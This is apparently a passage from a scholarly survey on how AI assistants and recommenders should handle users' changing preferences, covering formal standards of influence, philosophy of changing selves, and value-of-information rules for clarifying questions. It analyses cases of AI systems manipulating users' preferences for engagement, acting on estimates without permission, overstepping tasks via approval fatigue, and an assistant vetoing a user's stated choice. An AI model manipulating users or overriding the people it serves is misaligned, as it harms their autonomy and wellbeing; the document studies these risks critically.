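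The promise that ParetoUD harms no self is also weaker than it sounds. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his aim, so the assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, and he then drinks two. This satisfies ParetoUD because each of his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one. Yet his own score for his days falls from −1 to −5. The anxious self counts the anxiety against both outcomes, so it cancels out, and no self weighs the harm of becoming anxious.

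Vetoes are also harder to avoid when the agent is powerful, because the reachable selves include any that the agent could produce by manipulation, and adding a self can add a veto but never remove one. If an assistant were persuasive enough to turn Alice into someone who enjoyed being ill, that possible Alice could veto the assistant's reminders to the real Alice to take her medicine.

The table gives Carroll and colleagues' verdicts, assuming that Bob starts as his ordinary self and Derek starts with his ambition.

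| Standard | What scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Preferences at that step | Converts him, given three steps | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Preferences at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | Preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Myopic | Current preferences, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
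| Privileged | One chosen set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Natural shifts | Preferences he would have had without the agent | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Preferences at that step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable set, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The standards in the bottom two rows protect Bob, but they would also stop an AI trainer from nudging someone to exercise when she would later want it to. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them even for the times when she is tired. Her scores and the transitions between her two states are identical to Bob's, so a formula must recommend the same thing for exercise as for conspiracy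 theories.

One could answer that the model is incomplete because it omits what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the agent deceived anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could get everything relevant from people and turn it into scores. If they are right, no general formula over scores will be enough, and the standard must depend partly on how a preference came about.

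### Estimating a life without the agent

Some methods use an inaction baseline anyway, because a designer who can't define good influence may still be able to limit how much a system influences people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for systems that choose what people see online.

Their method first trains a model on records of what an existing recommender offered its users and what they chose. The records don't include preferences, so the researchers assume a formula that links preferences to choices. The model then learns which changing preferences would best explain the choices. It can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

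To estimate how users would change "naturally", the researchers simulate a recommender that picks items at random. They would have liked to know how preferences develop in someone who could take in all the available content, but no such person exists to supply the data. The penalty compares how much users would enjoy the items they chose, given the tastes the new recommender has produced, with how much they would enjoy the same items given the tastes a random one would have produced. An item that scores 0.9 by the first set of tastes and 0.2 by the second adds 0.7 to the measured shift.

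Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement alone did so, and scored 7.49 engagement points per user. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the items they chose scored −0.08, and judged by their natural preferences, −1.09. When the researchers gave all three scores equal weight in training, engagement fell by 30 per cent to 5.28, but the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57.

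The improvement was partly built in, because training raised the same scores that the researchers then used to judge the result. They had also designed the simulated world so that manipulation would be rewarded. The method still worked when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of their true preferences, which was a more informative test. By the true preferences, the penalised recommender's three scores totalled 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so a regulator who set a pass mark by such estimates could approve a manipulative system.

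A random recommender is also an odd stand-in for no recommender, because a person whose feed is random will still develop tastes in response to it. Similarly, an assistant that booked Alice's dinners at random would still affect her life considerably.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive to shift preferences instead of penalising the shift. Soothing Alice may raise her satisfaction by making her enjoy tonight's dinner more, and also by changing which dinners she wants. A path-specific objective gives credit only for the first effect. In training, it scores later dinners by the preferences a simulated Alice would have had if the assistant had followed some reference policy. Designers have to choose that policy, and they need a causal model of what affects her preferences to build the simulation.

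The assistant then has no reason to change Alice, but it may still change her by accident. The method is safe only if such accidents are mild, and Carroll and colleagues point out that they aren't mild for the simulated recommender in the same paper. They also class the method with natural shifts, which means Derek's assistant would still make him a poet.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, set a different target, which is that preferences should stay where they are. In their model, people move towards content they consume and like, and away from content they consume and dislike. A simple rule of this kind treats the person's preference $p$ and an item $v$ as arrows of length one, and replaces $p$ with

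$$p+\eta\,(p\cdot v)\,v$$

shrunk back to length one, where $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is. Let $\eta$ be 0.1. An item 30 degrees to the left of someone's taste moves them about 2.3 degrees to the left, and repeating it would in time bring them all the way round. If the next item is 30 degrees to the right of where they began, they return to within about a tenth of a degree of their starting point. A recommender can therefore keep people in place by balancing its offers, provided that it has suitable content and can learn their current tastes from their reactions.

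Judging the agent by the person's current preferences is the easiest of these methods to apply, because it doesn't require estimating what the person's life would have been like without the agent. But it treats those preferences as the ones to keep, which would be lock-in for someone like Charlie.

The problem is worse when the person already uses an agent. Suppose Alice has had her assistant for five years. "What she would want without it" could mean what she would want a year from now if someone switched it off today, or what she would want if she had never owned one. Researchers could estimate the first by switching off the assistants of some randomly chosen users and interviewing everyone later, though the result would include the after-effects of five years of use and perhaps some irritation at losing the assistant. They couldn't estimate the second this way, and people who never had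 an assistant probably differed from Alice to begin with.

All three methods have this problem. Carroll and colleagues train their user model on data from people whom earlier recommenders have influenced, so the users' "initial" preferences are only the ones they had when the new recommender arrived. A path-specific objective needs a reference policy for a household that has adjusted to the real one. A recommender designed to keep preferences stable will preserve the ones the previous recommender produced. Asking the person again doesn't help either, because a converted Bob will say he wants to stay converted.

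### Past selves, future selves and unknown ones

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asks whether a desire still matters once the person has lost it. Some desires are conditional on the person still having them when the time comes. If I want to swim this evening, I normally want to do so only if I still feel like it then, and nobody wrongs me by dropping the plan if I don't. Alice's wish for a particular restaurant on Friday is like this, so her assistant can disregard it once she no longer has it.

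Other desires have no such condition. In the example that Carroll and colleagues adapted for Derek, Parfit imagines that in his youth he most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it. He no longer wants to, though he hasn't come to think any less of poetry. Most of us would say the old desire gives him no reason to write poems now. But if a desire can count before we have it, as when we save for a retirement we don't yet long for, it isn't obvious why a desire should stop counting once we no longer have it.

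Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man she married as gone. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks it natural for her to feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

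The obvious objection is that the older man is her husband, has thirty more years of experience, and may have changed his mind for good reasons. Youthful ideals can be foolish, and a wife who treats every later doubt as another man's request will never find out. Parfit's reply would draw on his view of personal identity, on which what matters is how much memory, character and intention connect a person at two times. That connection comes in degrees. If it is weak enough, the older man's wishes have less claim to override the younger's than we usually suppose. This is some help with a man who has abandoned everything he stood for. It is little help with Alice, whose character is much the same whether or not she still wants salad. (Whether a representative should accept a promise like the wife's is a further matter, which turns on the person's authority to bind themselves.)

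Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives every self a share in the decision. A person choosing today should use a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose Alice's assistant can renew her diet plan or set up weekly dinners with her friends, and her selves rate the options like this:

- **Past Alice:** 10 for the diet, 0 for the dinners.
- **Present Alice:** 4 for the diet, 6 for the dinners.
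- **Future Alice:** 3 for the diet, 7 for the dinners.

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the diet scores $2+2+0.9=4.9$ and the dinners score $0+3+2.1=5.1$, so the dinners win. If the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the diet wins by 5.5 to 4.5. Present Alice prefers the dinners in both cases. The result depends heavily on weights that nobody can observe, though one could reasonably give less weight to selves who have less in common with the present one.

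Unlike the single-self standards, this approach lets Alice's old resolution count without making it decisive. But it has a problem when the assistant can choose which future self is counted. Suppose the assistant could soothe Alice into loving burgers so much that her new future self would rate a life of burgers at 20. Past Alice rates that life at 0 and present Alice rates it at 2, but the weighted total is $0+1+6=7$, which is higher than the total for either the diet or the dinners.

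We could put all the selves on a common scale, say from 0 to 10. The burger-lover's 20 would become a 10, the total would fall to 4, and the dinners would win again. But this would also hide real differences in how much a person cares, because someone who is barely interested in anything would use the whole range too. Carroll and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which each self adjusts its scores to win. If the ordinary Bob may raise his penalty for conspiracy theories until conversion is no longer worthwhile, the converted Bob may raise his reward in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

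Both Parfit and Pettigrew assume that we know roughly what each self would value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that for some choices we can't know this. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. A person can't know what it is like before trying it, and trying it will change what they care about. Paul thinks that having a first child can be like this. In such cases, people can't follow the usual advice to imagine the outcomes and choose the one they would value most, because they can't assign the values.

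One objection is that Alice can rely on other people's reports instead of imagining what having a child would be like. If nine in ten people like her are glad they had a child, her assistant can tell her so. Paul answers that such figures describe how other people fared, not what having a child would be like for Alice. The figures also come from parents, who may be glad because having a child changed them, just as all the vampires and the converted Bob are glad after their own changes.

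Pettigrew instead objects that not knowing how much one would value an outcome is a kind of uncertainty, which decision theory handles by assigning probabilities. Alice might give parenthood a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5, which averages 4. The best reply on Paul's behalf is that this lets Alice calculate an answer but doesn't show that she should follow it, since the numbers still describe how a changed Alice would feel. Paul proposes choosing by whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. An assistant can't work out whether Alice wants this by predicting her more accurately, because it is a preference she either has now or doesn't. It can find out what happened to others and tell her.

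### Judging the course of change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from psychological evidence that people construct many of their preferences, partly through acting and answering questions about what they want. An assistant that takes part in this can't be neutral, so they propose judging how the preferences develop instead of looking for the right set to satisfy. They treat a person's preferences as having layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to values. They say the agent should increase the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that meet five conditions.

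They call the conditions meta-preferences. Each one sets a limit on what the agent may do to a person over time:

- **Inner coherence:** the layers shouldn't conflict too much, as when Alice's wants and her values recommend different dinners every night.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the person shouldn't reject how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences shouldn't move too far, or too fast, from how they would have developed under a chosen baseline.
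- **Epistemic integrity:** the agent shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the agent is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

This goes further than ParetoUD, which Kanwal and Tran criticise because it would often recommend doing nothing. A limit still allows some influence, so Diana's trainer could nudge her a little under these rules. But the conditions separate good influence from bad only if someone can measure them, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiments.

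Coherence is the hardest to measure directly. Kanwal and Tran suggest treating each layer as a set of probabilities over actions and calculating how much the sets differ. Suppose Alice would order a burger with a probability of 80 per cent if she followed her immediate wants and 10 per cent if she followed her values. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures they mention, is then about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation is easy, but we can't observe those probabilities, because we see only whether Alice orders a burger and not which layer led her to do so. An assistant can also reach perfect coherence by lowering Alice's values to match her wants. If it soothes her until the probability is 80 per cent for both layers, the divergence is zero.

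Endorsement is easier, since interviewers can ask people whether they are happy with how the year went. But this uses the final-preferences standard as a minimum requirement, and the soothed Alice meets it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the answer depends on when people are interviewed. They mention asking over a longer period as an alternative, which would detect regret that comes and goes but not contentment that the assistant produced.

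Factual accuracy has the best measures. If Alice is 90 per cent sure that her diet affects her condition and it doesn't, the squared error of her belief is 0.81. If the second doctor's report brings her down to 20 per cent, the error falls to 0.04. An assistant that lied to her about her health would fail this test, at least where someone has reliable evidence of the truth, and Kanwal and Tran limit the condition to factual errors for that reason. They would allow no increase in expected error for any relevant belief, but that still permits selective honesty. An assistant could steer Alice by telling her only the reassuring facts about her health, and her beliefs would still become more accurate.

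Kanwal and Tran point to a measure of empowerment from information theory, which is how much a person's actions determine what happens next. If Alice can choose among four dinners and reliably gets the one she picks, she has two bits of control. If the assistant quietly replaces two of the dinners with the other two, so that only two different meals are possible, she has one bit. Researchers can calculate this in a small simulation. But Kanwal and Tran also want empowerment to cover the person's capacity to form new beliefs and preferences, and they give no formula for that. Empowerment is the only one of their five conditions that they don't write as a constraint.

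That leaves bounded influence to do most of the work of stopping manipulation. For each time $t$, it compares the person's average preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ with their average preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. No single $\Delta(t)$ may exceed one limit, and their sum may not exceed another. Lock-in counts as influence here, as it should, because the distance grows when the person stands still and the baseline moves.

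However, comparing averages is a mistake because opposite changes can cancel out. If an agent is equally likely to turn a moderate person into a zealot of the left or of the right, the average is still a moderate, so the measured influence is zero. The constrained standard of Carroll and colleagues would detect this influence because it compares whole distributions of preferences, and Kanwal and Tran could do the same.

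The baseline is a deeper problem, which they deliberately leave open. For a tutoring system, they suggest comparing the student with one who had a human tutor. They also accept that a person's existing course may be bad, as with addiction, in which case staying close to it wouldn't protect them. Nobody can observe the baseline for someone like Alice, because there is only one of her. A trial could estimate only the average effect on people like her.

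No one has yet set values for the limits or chosen a baseline, so no assistant can pass or fail. The choice of baseline alone could decide Alice's case. Compared with a life without an assistant, the one that soothed her has changed her preferences a lot. But if she had an earlier assistant that soothed her just as well, and the evaluators use that as the baseline, the current one hasn't changed them at all.

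## When asking the person is worth its cost

An assistant that isn't sure what Alice wants now can ask her, but answering takes some of her time and attention. Under decision theory, the assistant should estimate how much better it would do with her answer than without it, and ask her only if the expected improvement outweighs the time and attention she would spend.

### When a question pays for itself

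Suppose the assistant has to choose Alice's dinner. Serving the preference she holds now is worth 10 to her, and serving the wrong one is worth −10. Let $p$ be the assistant's confidence in whichever preference it thinks likelier, so that $p$ is at least one half. If it acts without asking, it expects $20p - 10$, as it did when renewing her diet plan. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it always earns 10. The answer is therefore worth

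$$10 - (20p - 10) = 20(1-p)$$

This is twice what her veto over that plan was worth, because a veto only prevents a loss, while an answer also lets the assistant serve the right dinner.

If interrupting Alice counts as a loss of 1, asking her is worthwhile when $20(1-p)$ is more than 1, or when $p$ is below 0.95. The table applies this test to the weekly signals about her restriction, using the confidence figures from the earlier update formula.

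| Assumed weekly change rate and latest signals | Likelier preference | Confidence in it | Value of an answer | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, long consistent run | Keep the restriction | 0.98 | 0.4 | No |
| 5%, then one contrary signal | Keep it | 0.78 | 4.4 | Yes |
| 5%, then two | Drop it | 0.57 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 5%, then three | Drop it | 0.84 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0%, 20 consistent signals, then two contrary | Keep it | almost 1 | almost 0 | No |

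The assistant that allows for change should ask after the first burger. Asking makes its choice of change rate less risky, because two weeks of misleading signals would lead to a question instead of a wrong update. But Alice would get about ten needless questions a year even if her preference never changed, because a fifth of her weekly signals are wrong.

The assistant that assumes fixed preferences is slow to update and to ask. After 20 consistent signals, it would need 18 contrary ones in a row before its confidence fell below 0.95. If Alice has changed her mind and a fifth of her signals are still wrong, the assistant will take about 30 weeks on average to ask her.

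Larger stakes raise the threshold. Suppose a wrong choice loses Alice 90 instead of 10, as it might if the assistant is about to pay for a year of meals that it can't cancel. The answer is then worth $100(1-p)$, and the assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.99. It would ask even after a long consistent run. But if Alice can swap a wrong dinner for the right one and end up only 2 worse off, the answer is worth only $2(1-p)$. That never exceeds 1, so the assistant should order and let her correct it.

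These sums cover only one dinner, but an answer may be useful for longer. Suppose the assistant is 98 per cent sure and expects no further signals. An answer today is worth 0.4 for this week's dinner, 0.36 for next week's and 0.32 for the one after. The value falls because Alice has more time to change her mind. By the third dinner, the combined value is enough to justify the question, though the first dinner alone was not.

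### Agents that weigh their questions

Real requests have more than two possible meanings. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form of the rule for agents built on language models. An agent with belief $b$ about what the user wants should ask question $q$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b_y)\Big] - \max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b) - c > 0$$

where $\mathrm{EU}(a \mid b)$ is the expected value of action $a$, $b_y$ is the agent's belief after hearing answer $y$, and $c$ is the cost of the question. The language model supplies the probabilities itself. It puts a number on each possible meaning, imagines how the user might reply, and estimates what it would believe after each reply.

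Two versions of the game Twenty Questions tested how the agent responds to stakes. Guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point, and identifying a patient's illness earned 10. With the same penalty per question in both versions, the agent kept asking about illnesses for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence had stopped.

Across all the tests, which also covered flights and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing Twenty Questions, it led by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05 per question but trailed by 0.90 when it was 0.10. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, so asking nothing would have been better. The models' probability estimates may be part of the problem, since their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy in medical diagnosis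 than in guessing animals.

The user may also correct the agent without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent, REVOIR, that accounts for this. When a user's question is ambiguous, REVOIR lists five things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to five possible clarifying questions, as well as what would happen if it acted without asking and the user corrected it. It asks only if the best question has a higher expected value than acting, after costs.

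In a test on household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk, when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. Extra questions can't remove information, so part of REVOIR's advantage must come from how it used the answers.

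In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answer, as the example of the easily swapped dinner suggests it should. The other methods didn't adapt this way. Letting ordinary reasoning models think for longer didn't help either, because they generally asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

Both of these methods treat the user's goal as fixed during the conversation, so they show how an agent can resolve an ambiguous request, but not how it can detect drift. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* examines a problem closer to drift, which is what an assistant should do once a known preference becomes doubtful. For each of 500 dialogues, three people picked the reply they liked best. They chose the reply that simply acted on the preference 90.4 per cent of the time when it was settled, but only 8.5 per cent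 of the time when the context had made it uncertain. In the uncertain cases, they usually preferred a question or a reply that offered several options.

That fits the rule well. But people also often chose a question after the user had revised the preference, with 44.6 per cent preferring a reply that asked for more information or checked before acting, and 26.2 per cent preferring one that just adopted the new preference. However, they were judging single exchanges, so they didn't have to put up with an assistant that checks every week.

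Eight models wrote their own replies to similar dialogues. They mainly acted on the old preference in 83 per cent of cases when it was settled, 59 per cent when it was uncertain and 52 per cent after a revision. Their difficulty was in choosing to ask. They could usually recognise a suitable reply, picking one from four options more than 80 per cent of the time even in the uncertain and revised cases (guessing would give 50 per cent), and when told which kind of reply to give, they managed it 95 per cent of the time.

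Instructions and worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this, and often made the models hedge even when the preference was settled. Training worked better. Among four smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable replies from 48.0 to 55.5 per cent. The share reached 65.5 per cent when the reward also encouraged the models to internally choose the strategy people had preferred.

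### What an interruption costs

The cost of a question depends on the person and the occasion, so setting it at 1 is a convenient assumption. If interrupting Alice costs 1 at home and 5 in a meeting, an assistant that is 78 per cent sure should ask her at home but not in the meeting. How much she minds questions is also a preference, so the assistant has to estimate it, and it can drift.

Li, Chen and colleagues (*Why Bother Me Again?*, 2026) tested whether agents can learn such preferences. Four simulated users, based on characters from two television comedies, each used an assistant in 99 sessions over four months. The users differed in 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, including when it should act alone and how it should ask for missing information. A user's preferences could also differ between work and private life. Users showed what they wanted only through their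 reactions, and five of each user's preferences changed during that time.

Assistants without memory chose the user's preferred setting 49.6 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 45.2 per cent expected from guessing. Three systems that retrieved passages from past sessions did no better. An assistant that kept a file of notes reached 59.2 per cent. When a preference changed, it chose correctly both before and after the change only 25.4 per cent of the time. It also tended to apply what a user wanted at work to their private life, or the reverse.

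The retrieval systems mostly found what the user and the assistant had talked about, not how the user had reacted. For example, one user objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. A retrieval system later returned the reminder without the objection, and the assistant wrongly chose to be more forthcoming. When the researchers told the assistants the right setting, they nearly always selected it, but some still didn't behave accordingly, tending to ask too little and guess the missing facts. The study had only four users, all sitcom characters, so these results are rough, but they suggest that assistants can't yet reliably detect when a question is unwelcome.

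Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else is waiting for the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for one person, who answers at most one question at a time and isn't always available. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time it takes to answer, and for each period in which a task remains unfinished. An agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, because it can continue that work while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions in the queue, so the agents can't determine this by each scoring only its own question.

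One method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were on average within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible and 18 to 31 per cent below those of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

In this model, an agent can also search old records before it asks. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has 10 per cent, so at some point it is better to ask. This approach is sensible for a fact such as which time zone a company uses for its accounts, but less useful for Alice's diet, because in the model whatever a search finds is correct, and her old messages may be out of date.

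### Learning from what people do next

An agent can sometimes learn what it needs without asking, by creating a situation in which the person's next action reveals the answer. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a robot guiding a pedestrian whose destination it doesn't know. The robot leads the way towards junctions where the pedestrian's choice of street will rule out most destinations, while staying on a good route to the most likely one. If the pedestrian unexpectedly turns off towards a café, the robot concludes that the destination has changed.

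In a cooking test of this idea, the robot does the steps that many recipes share, such as fetching common ingredients, and leaves the person the steps that belong to only a few. It also tracks which sets of the person's past actions could still belong to one recipe. When no set fits any recipe it knows, it infers that the person has switched recipes and works out which earlier steps are still useful.

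The simulations covered all 870 ways of switching between 30 recipes. After a switch, the robot identified the new recipe sooner than a method based only on observation, and the robot and its partner wasted fewer steps. In a single demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers started a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot soon recognised the change to a fruit parfait, while the observation-only method had difficulty identifying it until the last step.

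This is useful where talking is difficult, as on a noisy building site, and there is little harm in leaving someone to add the yogurt. With Alice, it could do more damage. The assistant could test whether she still wants her restriction by putting a burger at the top of tonight's menu and seeing whether she takes it. But the burger might tempt her, and the assistant would then record a lapse it had caused as a change of mind. The robot's model of people includes switched goals and random mistakes, but not temptation. Alice also can't refuse the test if she doesn't know it is happening.

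### When answers become less reliable

The value of a question falls quickly if the answer may be wrong. Suppose the assistant is 78 per cent sure ($p = 0.78$) and Alice's answers are right with probability $r$. If $r$ is greater than $p$, the assistant should follow her answer, which is then worth $20(r-p)$. On a calm morning with $r$ at 0.99, it is worth 4.2. On a tired evening with $r$ at 0.8, it is worth only 0.4, so the question is no longer worth asking. An assistant that knows this can wait for the morning, but it could also use that knowledge to ask when she will give the most convenient answer.

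The wording of the question matters just as much. Alice will say yes to "Shall I order the burger?" whether she is having a lapse or has given up her diet, so a yes won't tell the agent which is true. She might answer "Is tonight an exception?" differently in the two cases. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that programming agents let users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach.

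Researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they respond when AI agents request permission. They concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than individual approvals did.

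This problem, known as approval fatigue, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought if they look like familiar boilerplate. Some users of AI agents stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action in advance, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

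A question can be almost worthless if the person tends to say yes out of habit. Suppose the assistant is 78 per cent sure that Alice wants to keep her restriction and asks her to confirm it. If she says yes automatically half the time and answers truthfully otherwise, her answer is worth 2.2 instead of 4.4. If she says yes automatically nine times in ten, it is worth about 0.4. An assistant that doesn't allow for habit will do worse than these figures suggest, because it will treat each automatic yes as proof. Even when only half her answers are automatic, there is about a one in eight chance that she has dropped the restriction despite saying yes.

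An agent deciding whether a question is worth asking should therefore count the harm the question does to later answers. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty and acknowledge that this is a simplification. A better rule would penalize the tenth question in a day more than the first.

Designers can also reduce the number of questions an agent asks by making its mistakes less serious. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported an 84 per cent fall in permission requests from its programming agent after letting it act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage it can do. Not every decision in Alice's life has an equivalent, but an assistant could order one week of meals instead of a year's supply.

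### When the agent is too sure to ask

The assistant uses its own estimate to decide whether that estimate needs checking, so when it is confident and wrong, it expects to learn nothing from a question and doesn't ask. REVOIR has the same weakness in how it predicts corrections. In its tests on factual questions, it set the probability of a user correcting an answer to one minus the agent's confidence in the most likely meaning, so a confident agent assumes the user is satisfied.

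Scheduled questions would help because they don't depend on the estimate. Asking Alice about her diet once a quarter would lose 4 points a year, while serving a preference she had dropped would lose 20 points every week. But the assistant also has to believe her answer. If it assumes that preferences never change, it may put the odds at a trillion to one that she wants the restriction. Even if it treats her direct statements as 99 per cent reliable, one clear "no" would only reduce those odds to about ten billion to one, and it would keep refusing her burgers.

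A well-calibrated assistant would avoid this mistake, but it would still value Alice's answer only as evidence about what she wants. If it were 99 per cent sure that she would agree to send her doctor a record of her meals, the answer would be worth 0.2 by the dinner figures, and it would send the record without asking. It would probably be right about her preference, but Alice might still object because she had never given permission.

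The same thing can happen when Alice doesn't reply. Dong and colleagues say that users should be free to decline questions, and after a hard month she may well ignore them. After five contrary signals, the assistant with the 5 per cent change rate puts the probability that she has dropped her restriction at 97 per cent. Another question is then worth only about half a point, so the assistant stops asking, acts on its estimate and removes the restriction, though she never told it to.

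## Which changes need the person's own authority

An assistant that is 97 per cent sure Alice has dropped her restriction is probably right, but it still doesn't have her permission. Similarly, a neighbour who is certain you would lend him your ladder should still ask before he takes it, because even knowing you better would not give him your permission.

Consulting Alice can therefore provide both evidence and authorisation. The value-of-information rule treats her answer as evidence, which is worth less the surer the assistant already is. Her authorisation is worth the same whether the assistant is 60 or 99 per cent sure.

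In the meantime, the assistant can still note that she has probably changed her mind and keep acting on her last instruction until she says otherwise. It would then have one record of what she probably wants and another of what she has authorised. But if every difference between them needed her approval, she would soon be approving requests without reading them, so only some changes can be worth asking her about.

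### Keeping the old values or following the new ones

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Lang's adviser keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they would like to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. Suppose the user is a lapsed vegetarian staying with a generous host who serves meat. The adviser brings up the user's wish to give up meat, and the user replies that they don't see themselves in that description.

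Lang calls the adviser's difficulty the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values the user professes now. He gives three possible explanations for the user's reply. As with Alice's burger, the adviser's model may have been wrong from the start, or the user's values may really have changed. The third possibility is that the user still holds the value but denies it, through self-deception or weakness of will, perhaps to excuse a failure to live up to it.

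If the user is honest and knows themselves well, their wording distinguishes the first two. "I never wanted that" suggests a bad model, and "I no longer want that" suggests a real change. But someone who is strongly tempted may sincerely say either.

Lang explains this with an idea from the philosopher Agnes Callard, that some values can't be weighed against each other from a common standpoint. The vegetarian's considered view gives no weight to the pleasure of eating meat, yet the vegetarian still feels that pleasure and sometimes gives in to it. Lang thinks the adviser should support the considered view by default, but not always, because the view a person doesn't yet endorse may be the better one. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong.

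Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser can compare the user's behaviour over long periods, and the user knows first-hand what their life is like. Each can challenge the other and must give reasons. If a user says that utilitarianism has become too demanding, the adviser might ask what they felt when it suggested giving more to charity. It might also ask whether other commitments once seemed too hard and what makes this one different. They may conclude that the user now accepts a milder duty to help others, or that the user was never a utilitarian.

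The user also has to show that they really hold the new values, though not that the values are good. This burden of proof is heavier when the change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. Lang admits that explaining new values tends to turn into defending them.

There is a good statistical reason for such a burden. Suppose only one in five of the sudden reversals people announce in the evening is real. Alice gives a reason that is three times as common among people with a real change of heart as among people having a lapse. This raises the probability that her change is real from 20 to 43 per cent, and a second independent reason of the same strength would raise it to 69. But temptation makes people good at finding reasons. If people having a lapse give such reasons just as often, her explanation is no evidence that the change is real, however well she argues.

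### Who judges the explanation

In Lang's proposal, the adviser decides whether to revise its models. He says this creates friction that holds users to account without vetoing their choices, since the adviser does nothing more than refuse revisions that lack good reasons. That description fits an adviser, because the vegetarian can listen to the objection and then eat the meat. But a representative also places the orders, so if Alice's assistant declines to revise its record, it vetoes her choice and she doesn't get the burger.

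The veto is more serious when she has fewer other options. If she can order from the restaurant herself, the assistant has delayed her by five minutes. If it controls her only means of payment, she can't order until she persuades the assistant, which also decides whether her argument is good enough.

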